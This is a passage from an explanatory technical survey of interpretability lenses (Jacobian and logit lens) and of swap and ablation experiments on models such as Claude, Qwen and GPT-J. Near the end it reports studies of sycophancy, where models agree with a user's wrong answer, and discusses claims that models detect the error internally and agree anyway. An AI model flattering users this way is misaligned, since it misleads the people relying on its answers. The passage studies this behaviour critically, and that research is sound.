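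The Jacobian lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the reason for this is less clear. The states there might contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they might contain something that the lens fails to find. *R-Lens* tests this by changing how the derivatives are calculated. To keep errors from building up over many layers, it treats the σ of each main normalization as a constant, as researchers do when they freeze LayerNorm, and simplifies the derivatives of the multilayer perceptrons in a similar way. At the word "Verona", the modified lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. At "sushi", the modified lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens.

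At least some of the noise therefore comes from the method. The vector for "sushi" may overlap with that for "Japan" from the start, so this doesn't mean the model has worked out the country by layer 2. The change gave no advantage on the smallest models tested, and its benefit grew with model size.

### The GPT-2 comparison

On Claude, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The forum post with the word-frequency check on GPT-2 Small, discussed earlier, found the same weakness in a more extreme form. Its author measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers, with median ranks between 1 and 43. The Jacobian lens's median ranks were in the thousands in early layers and fell to about 5 to 38 only in the last two. On GPT-2 Medium, the post reports that the Jacobian lens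 did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks listed there slightly favour the logit lens, at 220 against 221.

The author then tried several fixes. Calculating the matrices from 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence cut the Jacobian lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the other lens in every comparison. Subtracting the constant term W_U β made both lenses worse and did not change which one did better.

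This metric measures how well the lens predicts the next token, but the lens is meant to show intermediate concepts. If a state contains "Mars" as a step toward predicting "red", a lens that ranks "Mars" first shows the intermediate concept but gets the next token wrong. A low score is therefore expected from a lens that shows such concepts, though a lens that shows nonsense would score low too.

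In the post's other, more relevant test, the author measured how well each lens predicted each of the next five tokens at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. J_ℓ includes effects on later positions, so the Jacobian lens should have some advantage in this test, but it did worse on all five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 8 nats correspond to a factor of about 3,000 in probability. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to about 7.2 for the third, then stayed level.

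Gaps this large suggest that something is wrong with the readout itself. Giving all 50,257 tokens equal probability gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. GPT-2 Small's final predictions had a perplexity of 19.4 in the experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, which corresponds to a loss of about 3 nats. If the logit lens does no better than that at layer 9, the Jacobian lens's loss is at least 11 nats. That is worse than giving every token equal probability, so the Jacobian lens must be putting high probability on wrong tokens.

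*Anthropic's J-Lens* suggests a reason. It also reports that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting GPT-2 Medium's next token, and traces this to a few directions that J_ℓ amplifies about ten times as much as the residual connection does. These directions give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Replacing J_ℓ with J_ℓ + λI, where λ is adjustable, improved the score at every layer. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Some improvement is unsurprising because a large λ turns the formula into the logit lens, so only the lead of 0.019 suggests that J_ℓ adds something useful. Some of the analysis also used as few as 32 samples.

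Even the five-token test is only partial, because the lens averages over many contexts and all later positions. It may not predict the next five tokens of a particular text, and an intermediate concept may never appear in the text at all. GPT-2 is also a model on which the logit lens works unusually well, and its two smaller versions may compute few intermediate steps for a lens to detect. Small size can't fully explain the different results, because Qwen3.5-0.8B has only about twice as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium. However, the tutorial tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on intermediate concepts, which neither GPT-2 analysis did. Running the six prompt sets on GPT-2, limited to items it answers correctly, would show whether the model or the metric accounts for the difference.

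### Dogs, cats and word priors

A comparison using images controls for a lens's general preference for certain words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only a small adapter, which turns each image patch into a vector that the language model processes like a token.

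On pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" until the middle layers, even on patches showing the dog. The Jacobian lens read those patches as "dog" from layer 12. The logit lens result suggests that the language model gradually builds the concept of a dog, while the Jacobian lens result suggests that the concept arrives from the adapter. But a lens biased toward one of the two words could produce either pattern.

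The researchers therefore compared "dog" with "cat" on six pictures of dogs and six of cats. They scored each lens by the share of dog patches where it ranked "dog" above "cat", minus the share of cat patches where it did the same. A lens that always ranks "dog" higher scores zero. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50 of 78, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on cat patches.

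A separate classifier trained on the adapter's output could already distinguish the main object from the background almost perfectly. This supports the Jacobian lens result, although telling an object from its background is easier than telling a dog from a cat.

The result didn't hold for three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that used the same kind of adapter. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals only weakly in these models, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. The Qwen models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and reinforcement learning task as well as size, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to scale. They also averaged their derivatives over 23 images instead of a large body of text, which makes this a narrower version of the lens. It would be wise to run a control like this one before using either lens on a new model.

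### What the average leaves out

Suppose the layer in the Paris example subtracts 60 percent of the score only when "Paris" already appears in the text, which happens in one context out of ten. The derivative is 0.4 in that context and 1 in the other nine, so the average is 0.94. The Jacobian lens multiplies Paris's early score of 5 by 0.94 and gets 4.7. It therefore ranks Paris above Rome on every prompt with these early scores, including those where the layer subtracts and the model answers "Rome".

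The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small lowers a word's score only if the word has already appeared in the text. Most words haven't appeared in most texts, so an average over ordinary text should include little of this suppression. The Jacobian lens may therefore correct for what later layers usually do but still miss what they do on a particular prompt.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to express a concept. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. But averaging over all positions also includes some that contribute mostly noise. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, its score for intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1,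 but with only the strongest 1 percent, it fell to 16.5.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and use a refinement called the J++-lens, which sorts states into eight clusters and averages the derivatives within each. It then combines the eight resulting matrices using weights, some of them negative, chosen so that the lens shows the known intermediate step on a set of practice tasks. This can reduce the noise, but the lens still uses one matrix per layer for all prompts. It also relies more on labelled examples than the original method does, so a high score on similar tasks is weaker evidence that the lens would find an unknown concept.

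A readout can avoid averaging by using a separate linear map for each input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model's whole computation on one input can be rewritten as an equivalent linear system by treating its nonlinear terms as constants when taking derivatives. Such a map would include the subtraction from Paris on the prompts where it happens. But it would also include the step from "France" to "euro" on the prompts where that happens, so it could rank the answer above the intermediate concept, as regression does.

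## Testing whether the model uses what the readout names

A readout can match a model's output on every prompt without showing anything the model uses. For example, a model might write its answer into the residual stream twice, in different directions, with later layers reading only one copy. A readout of the other copy would predict the output perfectly, but deleting that copy would not change the output.

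A readout can be informative even when it rarely matches the model's output. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied a Jacobian lens spanning 39 layers to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. The lens's top token matched the model's output only 2 percent of the time. But on the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens still recovered "Italy", a word the prompt doesn't contain.

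Finding out what a model uses therefore takes a change to the state itself.

### Removing, swapping and copying

The simplest change is to remove a direction, which researchers call ablation. If d is the direction that a lens assigns to some word, scaled to length 1, then h · d measures how far the state extends along it, and

h′ = h − (h · d) d

has no component along d. If the output changes, the later layers were using something in that direction. They may have been using it for some other purpose than the word suggests, and self-repair can hide the loss of something they did use.

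A swap intervention tests a more specific prediction. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a state, and the researcher knows in advance which new answer should follow. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the formula

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the lens directions of the old and new words. V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each direction in the state, and σ swaps the two amounts. The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same.

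Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state (5.6, 0.8, 2) consists of 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The swap changes the state to (4, 4, 2), which has 1 unit of "spider", 5 of "ant" and the same remainder. The pseudoinverse matters because the two directions overlap. A plain dot product would give 4 units of "ant" in the original state, 3 of which come from "spider".

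Patching replaces the whole state at one position with the state from another prompt, as in the experiment that copied the state at "Tower" into a sentence about the Colosseum, so it can't show which part of the state matters.

### From eight legs to six

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the top answer became 6.

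A swap can also change words that come before the one it targets. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" at the start of the next line, which Claude ends with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changes the ending to "morning light", so the model uses the planned rhyme to choose the word before it.

To measure how often such swaps work, the researchers used 50 factual prompts with one unstated intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind and counted a success only if the answer implied by the new concept ranked first. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

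Another experiment kept the swap the same and varied the question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the answers for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none.

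Most failures occurred when the original state was only weakly aligned with the old concept's direction, so there was little to swap. The model might compute with small numbers in some other way, or it might represent "three" along a direction that the lens misidentifies. Either could explain a failed swap.

The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split it into a combination of 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's produced the intended answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for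 the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, the success rate fell to 6 percent. Later layers therefore seem to rely mainly on the lens part, even though most of the concept's representation lies outside it.

The same tests can compare lenses. On the factual prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded substantially more often on all three Claude models. The Jacobian lens matches the output least well, so choosing a lens by that match would have picked the wrong one for finding directions the model uses.

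The removal test somewhat favours the Jacobian lens because the lens's directions come from measured effects on the output. The swap test is fairer because the lens's direction for "ant" comes from what makes the model more likely to produce "ant", and that calculation doesn't involve "6".

### Whether a swap smuggles in the answer

The direction for "spider" might still contain a little of "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of "6". Swapping them would then change the answer directly, so a successful swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a subtler version of this problem. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. A model could then work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, and add the two, without going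 from France to Paris.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers and comparing the depths at which the swaps took effect. If swapping an intermediate concept worked only through a hidden trace of the answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate-concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. Nanda, who wrote the review, considers this good evidence against both versions of the objection.

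An arithmetic example further weakens the objection. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude has to work out 21 and then 42 to reach 49. Replacing the direction for 42 with the one for 63 in Sonnet 4.5 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing the direction for 21 with the one for 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the direction for 63 worked only by carrying a trace of one particular answer, it couldn't have raised the probability of both answers.

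The researchers also changed these numbers in Opus 4.5 without using lens directions. They took the average state over prompts where an intermediate result had one value, subtracted the average for another value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing the 21 worked around layer 71 (on their scale from 0 to 100), changing the 42 around layer 79, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers. The lens shows the three numbers at the same depths.

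### What replicated on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B and reported the results in the review. They calculated the Jacobian lens from only 25 prompts, wrote new test sets to suit a weaker model, and measured how much a swap raised the probability of the new answer.

The team reproduced the results for prompts in other languages, both for reading concepts and for swapping them, and the results for misspelled words. Scores were low on passages that evoke a concept, but the team counts this experiment as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked well above others. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model named when asked to think of, say, a sport. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suggests the team may have made mistakes or the model may not be capable enough.

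On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had a modest effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda's explanation is that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. If so, swapping France for Japan also moves the state partway from Paris towards Tokyo, which swapping the answers does more directly. The effect of swapping intermediate concepts would then be poor evidence that Qwen goes through an intermediate step. Repeating the comparison with less closely related pairs, such as "spider" and "8", would test this explanation.

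Wang and Reid got stronger effects from the same model with a lens calculated from 1,000 prompts. Their swaps redirected the answer in 47 of 90 trials on two-step questions, of which the unaltered model answered 57 correctly. The experiment that applied one swap to many questions succeeded in 80 of 192 trials, close to the 76 on Claude. But these success rates can't show whether a swap works through the intermediate concept or through a trace of the answer, which Nanda's comparison also left open.

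One result from Claude did not replicate in Qwen. When asked whether someone had implanted a thought, Claude reported a word such as "lightning" in most trials if that word's direction had been added to the user's message. Wang and Reid tested 101 words this way in Qwen, and none ranked higher than 173rd.

### Spanish passages and line breaks

A swap that works on one task can do nothing on another, even when the readout shows the same word in both. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and set four kinds of task. They then exchanged the direction for the passage's language with that of another language across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

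| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The second task is one of several that use the language as a step towards another answer. With the swap, Claude's answer changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello", and from "Peseta" to "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro. Over eight passages, the answers to these two questions and to the direct question followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the continuations and the detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. Yet the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four kinds of task.

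The readout showed "Spanish" while Claude was continuing the passage in Spanish. Claude clearly uses information about the language to continue the text, but the swap suggests that it doesn't get that information from the direction the lens decodes as "Spanish". This conclusion is most secure for the question tokens, where the researchers made the swap. Claude could still have used the same direction at the passage's own tokens, which it can read through attention.

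Line length shows the opposite mismatch, where the model uses something the readout doesn't name. Claude read passages with line breaks at a regular width. When it continued them, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, number words appeared at 20 positions in one passage and Claude answered "46". Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at still more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

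The pattern held over 11 passages. In the continuation task, making the swap at every position didn't move the line breaks, but this is weak evidence because a swap can't do much when neither number is present. The stronger evidence is that Claude wraps lines correctly even though the readout contains no number. A researcher who searched the readout for a line count would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't keeping one.

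Wang and Reid looked for both patterns in Qwen3.6-27B by checking when the words were readable, but they did not swap them. The name of a passage's language appeared only when the task required it, whereas in Claude it appeared regardless. Line counts hardly ever appeared, even when Qwen was asked for one. Neither result contradicts the findings on Claude, but Wang and Reid found no example in Qwen's readout of a language name that was present but unused.

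Wang and Reid also argue that a Jacobian lens can't distinguish a concept the model lacks from one it holds but isn't using, because the lens is built entirely from effects on the output. The Spanish passages count against the general form of this claim, since "Spanish" appeared in the readout on tasks where swapping it changed nothing. The lens averages effects over many texts, so it can show a concept that is unused on one prompt as long as the concept affects the output on others.

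A model can also use the same direction for different purposes at different depths. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues described France without naming it and asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the first task, but it made Claude about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer in the second, on average over 63 such items. Claude apparently uses the earlier representation to avoid the word. Removing the direction in layers 75 to 92 made the word less likely in both tasks.

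In a broader ablation, the researchers tested which tasks depend on lens directions by removing the ten strongest at every position, except those for words already among the model's ten most likely outputs. Over the widest range of layers, this cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but had essentially no effect on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps replaced those it would otherwise have held internally.

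### "Texas" in two places

A readout can also show the same word at two positions when the model uses it at only one. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a tool for reading and editing states and tests it on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The Jacobian lens shows "Texas" from layer 6 at the token "Dallas" and from layer 23 at the last token, "is".

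Their version of the swap removes the old word's component and adds a multiple of it, here four times as much, along the new word's direction. When applied at the city's name, the swap produced the new state's capital for 92 percent of 40 pairs of American cities and the new country's capital for 98 percent of a similar set of cities from around the world. When applied at the last token, it succeeded on at most 8 percent of the American set and 22 percent of the world set. Using the logit lens's directions at the city's name succeeded on 38 and 25 percent, respectively, and random changes of the same size never worked.

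Zahedi and colleagues also copied whole states from a prompt about Oakland into the Dallas prompt. Copying the state at the city's name gave the new answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the state at the last token showed the reverse. The information that determines the answer therefore moves from the city's name to the last token at around that depth, after which editing the state at the city's name no longer changes the answer.

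They conclude that the model works out the capital from the "Texas" at "Dallas" and not from the one at the last token. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second. Exchanging "Texas" for "California" at the last token made the model answer "California". This may mean that the model doesn't use "Texas" there, or only that the swap changed the output before it could change any further step. The second explanation is possible because, near the top of the network, a word's Jacobian-lens direction comes to resemble the direction that makes the model output the word.

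The edits also complicate one of the tool's readings. For cities outside the United States, the capital usually appears at the last token no later than the country does, a pattern the researchers compare to a memorized link from city to capital. But changing the country at the city's name redirected 98 percent of the answers, and that swap should have had little effect if the model had gone straight from city to capital.

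### Edits that create unusual states

Swapping in "ant" leaves the rest of the state about spinning webs, a combination the model may never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that edits of this general kind sometimes leave the range of natural states. For example, if all natural states lie within 5 units of the origin, taking the first coordinate from (4, 0) and the second from (0, 4) gives (4, 4), which is outside that range at about 5.7 units from the origin.

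An unusual state might activate a part of the network that ordinary text does not, and that part might happen to produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, but an edit could activate them. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to identify which of about 1.4 million interventions had succeeded only because of them.

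Checking whether an edited state looks normal did not identify the edits that worked through a hidden pathway. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance, because these edits were often closer to natural states than the others. A better check reruns the edited model while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on ordinary prompts that lead to the same output. If the preference for the new answer disappears, the edit depended on abnormal activity. This check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal.

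Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia without added pathways depended on out-of-range activity. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did. That setting was a grammar task in which they trained a direction to change the answer but kept it out of the part of the state that normally carries the information. Training the directions seems to account for much of this dependence. When they trained directions on the models with added pathways that took neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 percent of successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through those pathways.

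Lens directions should be less prone to this because nobody trains them to make swaps succeed, but that is an inference, since none of Liu and Chen's interventions used a lens. Noise is a more certain problem. Yan and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small changes, but a swap is a large change. Nanda expects errors in the directions to matter more for edits than for reading, because removing an inaccurate direction leaves part of the concept behind and adding one brings in something unrelated.

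Edits could also damage the model, which would explain a wrong answer but hardly why an edit towards "ant" gives 6 and one towards French gives Victor Hugo. Experiments on longer text need more care. If a researcher suppresses "fake" and the model stops saying that a scenario is fake, the edit may only have stopped it from writing the word. Nanda raises this concern about the experiments in which Claude writes at length.

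### Controls for a sound test

A test of an intermediate step should use questions the model answers correctly without any edit. Huginn-0125, a small model that Wang and Reid also tested, answered only 25 of 90 two-step questions correctly. Its 5 successful swaps out of 90 are therefore weak evidence of how it reaches correct answers.

The test also needs edits of the same size in other directions. When Wang and Reid removed the direction of an unrelated word, none of Qwen's 36 correct answers changed, but when they removed the direction of the concept the question was about, 10 did. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B on prompts that presuppose something false, adds a stricter comparison. Editing along the target word's direction produced 11 corrections, while editing along a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction produced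 none. The edit along the true word's direction disturbed the output as much as the successful edit did, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference.

Swapping the intermediate concept may change the model's output only because the swap also inserts the answer directly. To rule this out, researchers should also swap the answer itself and compare the effects of the two swaps across a range of layers. A single success rate, or a comparison at one layer, isn't enough.

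To interpret a failed swap, researchers need a control in which they copy the whole state from a prompt that contains the new concept. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped words in antonym and translation tasks, they succeeded at most 7 percent of the time, but copying the whole state worked 80 to 88 percent of the time. The state therefore contained information that the model used but the lens directions did not capture. The Jacobian lens ranked these words poorly at their own positions, which would have been a warning sign.

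When removing one concept's direction has no effect, a test that removes more directions is needed. Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, and removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 correct answers intact. Removing the ten directions that best described each state left only 6 intact. Later passes could evidently rebuild one missing direction, but not all ten. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions for random words, at least 87 percent of answers stayed the same in each of the three models they tested, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the loss.

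Researchers should also check the strength of a swap, since doubling it helped on Claude but cut Ouro's success rate from 38 to 7 percent. If they report only the layer where an edit works best, they should choose that layer on one set of prompts and measure success on another. Zahedi and colleagues did this for their swaps by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, and their success rates changed by no more than 5 percentage points.

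## When an early layer favours the right answer and the output is wrong

A model sometimes answers wrongly although a readout from one of its middle layers favours the right answer. This looks like strong evidence that the model knows something it doesn't say. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) began with that conjecture, and later studies report this mismatch between readout and output in other settings.

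The pattern has at least three other possible explanations. The layer's activations may not yet reflect the misleading part of the prompt. The researchers may have picked the layer because its answers were right. Or they may have scored only a few candidate words, one of which must score highest even if the readout ranks all of them low.

### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues used few-shot prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the question. A prompt might contain 40 film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review to label. In one version every label was correct. In another, the researchers swapped the labels, so every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets.

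GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it became twice as likely to choose the particular wrong label that fit the false pattern, which shows that it was imitating the examples and not just making more random errors.

The researchers then read every layer with the logit lens. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt up to layer 13, and on all but two datasets the two diverged between layers 13 and 14. Above that depth, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. The researchers call this fall "overthinking". They also measured what happens when the model stops early, by setting the output of the late layers to zero (after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX). The average accuracies, in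 percent, were:

| Model | False examples, whole model | False examples, stopped early | Correct examples, whole model | Correct examples, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain for GPT-NeoX could easily be due to chance. The gain for GPT-J is large, but it reverses only part of the drop caused by the false examples. At layer 16, those examples have already caused 16 points of the eventual 28-point drop.

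Nearly all of GPT-J's gain comes from removing the late attention heads. Removing only these heads raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6 percent, while removing only the late multilayer perceptrons left it at 38.0 percent. The researchers therefore looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. They picked the five that did this most on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 other datasets, this closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on average and hardly affected accuracy with correct examples. Removing five random heads made little difference. When only half the labels were false, removing the chosen heads closed 15.1 percent of the gap.

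### Late context or overridden knowledge

Removing the heads shows that they cause a good part of the error, but not that GPT-J had settled on the right answer and then overrode it. These heads carry the false labels from the examples to the position where the model answers. Without them, the model behaves more as if it had never processed the labels, whether or not its early layers had settled on an answer.

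Several of the study's results fit the simpler account, that the early layers haven't yet incorporated the labels. Below the critical depth, accuracy differs little between true and false examples. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the harmful heads sit late in the network because they depend on information about the examples that earlier layers haven't computed.

They also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset. A model can learn which letter goes with which sentiment only from the examples, and early readouts of these labels were no better than chance. With the ordinary labels, the early layers seem to rely on what the label words mean. So the lens recovers information about the review's sentiment from the state, but nothing suggests that the model has compared this information with the examples and disregarded it.

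The final answer may also not be a mistake. GPT-J was trained to continue text, and after 40 reviews with swapped labels, "Negative" is a sensible prediction for a positive review. Stopping early improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so some of the gain is unrelated to false labels.

Instructions can also take effect late. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a 28-layer model that has been told not to say a certain word. The logit lens gives the forbidden word almost no probability through layer 21. When the model goes on to obey, the word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls. When it disobeys, the probability keeps rising. This pattern can be explained by the instruction changing the prediction only in the last few layers, without assuming that the layer-25 readout is a real answer that the obedient model is hiding.

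### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's incorrect opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In one condition they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average.

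In Llama 3.1 8B, the readouts from the first ten layers favour neither the right answer nor the user's. Around layers 16 to 19, the readout moves towards the right answer if the user gave no opinion and towards the user's answer if they did. With an opinion in the prompt, the right answer does not gain a strong lead at any layer. Wang and colleagues observe that the opinion prevents the preference for the right answer from emerging. The paper still describes the effect as an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers, although the readouts show no earlier right answer for those layers to override.

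Their intervention doesn't supply one either. They copied the state from the prompt without an opinion into the prompt with an opinion, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 percent. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, and only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it. Copying the state there amounts to copying the other prompt's answer, so it would work regardless of where in the network that answer had formed.

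*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. In each of twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differs between true and false statements, and again by how much it differs between users with right and wrong opinions. The two lists of top heads had a median of 67 percent in common. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69 to 70 percent.

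This is better evidence that the model uses information about the error than any readout in these studies. Gemma normally relies on these heads to resist a mistaken user, so some information about the mistake must reach its reply. But the title's claim is about the cases where the model agrees with the user. The rise from 28 to 81 percent comes from cases where the intact model would have disagreed, so it doesn't show whether the model registers the error in cases where it already agreed. Gemma's accuracy on isolated statements also didn't change, which shows that it can judge those without the shared heads.

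Pandey also used the logit lens to check whether earlier layers favour the right answer. Pandey averaged the log-odds of the right answer over its opposite across trials where the model disagreed with the user, then subtracted the same average for trials where it agreed. This gap peaked at 20.1 about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B and fell to 8.9 at the output. In Mistral-7B it fell from a peak of 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey interprets the peaks as the model detecting the error and then overriding that detection.

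But the gap could be large even if the lens never favoured the right answer when the model agreed. For example, the gap would be 20 if the log-odds for the right answer were +15 on trials where the model disagreed and −5 on trials where it agreed. The gap would also shrink if the late layers made all the logits smaller, as entropy neurons do. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the output, so there was no earlier peak to explain.

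### Picking the layer after seeing the results

Suppose a researcher divides a network into five blocks of layers and reads each block's answer to a yes-or-no question. If each answer is an independent random guess, all five are wrong with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so at least one is right 97 percent of the time. With four options, the figure is still 76 percent. Finding that some layer had the right answer is therefore hardly evidence of anything, unless the researcher can predict which layer it will be.

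Choosing one layer for a whole dataset does less harm, but it still inflates the result. If 32 layers guess independently on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them scores about 60 percent on average. With 1,000 questions, it scores about 53 percent. Neighbouring layers of a real network tend to agree, so there are fewer independent chances and the inflation is smaller. A researcher can remove it by choosing the layer on one set of questions and scoring it on another, where a layer that guesses averages 50 percent.

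Luck in selecting the best layer can't explain the result for GPT-J. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of 28 equally good layers would appear about 3 points better than the average layer, but the measured gain is 10 points. The divergence also appears at the same depth on nearly every dataset, so the results on each dataset support the others. The gains for GPT-2 XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points) are small enough that selection could have produced them.

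### Scoring only a few labels

The few-shot and sycophancy studies compare only a handful of labels, not the whole vocabulary. For tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues count a readout as correct if it gives the right label a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. This is a good way to cancel a lens's fixed preference for one word. But a readout can count as correct even when both labels rank around 5,000th in the vocabulary, and the favoured label should not then be called the model's intermediate prediction.

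Wang and colleagues rescale the logits of A, B, C and D so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Logits of 12, 6, 0 and 0 give scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Logits of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00 give the same scores, although a layer with these logits hardly distinguishes the letters.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as fake-news detectors. Each model had to say whether an article was real or fake by answering A or B, and the letters were randomly assigned to the two answers for each article. A layer counted as correct only if the right letter ranked first in the whole vocabulary. By that standard, accuracy on the original articles is near zero until about layer 22 of 32. Random guessing between A and B would score 50 percent. These layers score lower because they mostly rank neither letter first,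 and their top token is often an ordinary word, so the low accuracy isn't evidence that they misjudge the news. This scoring can hide which of the two letters a layer favours.

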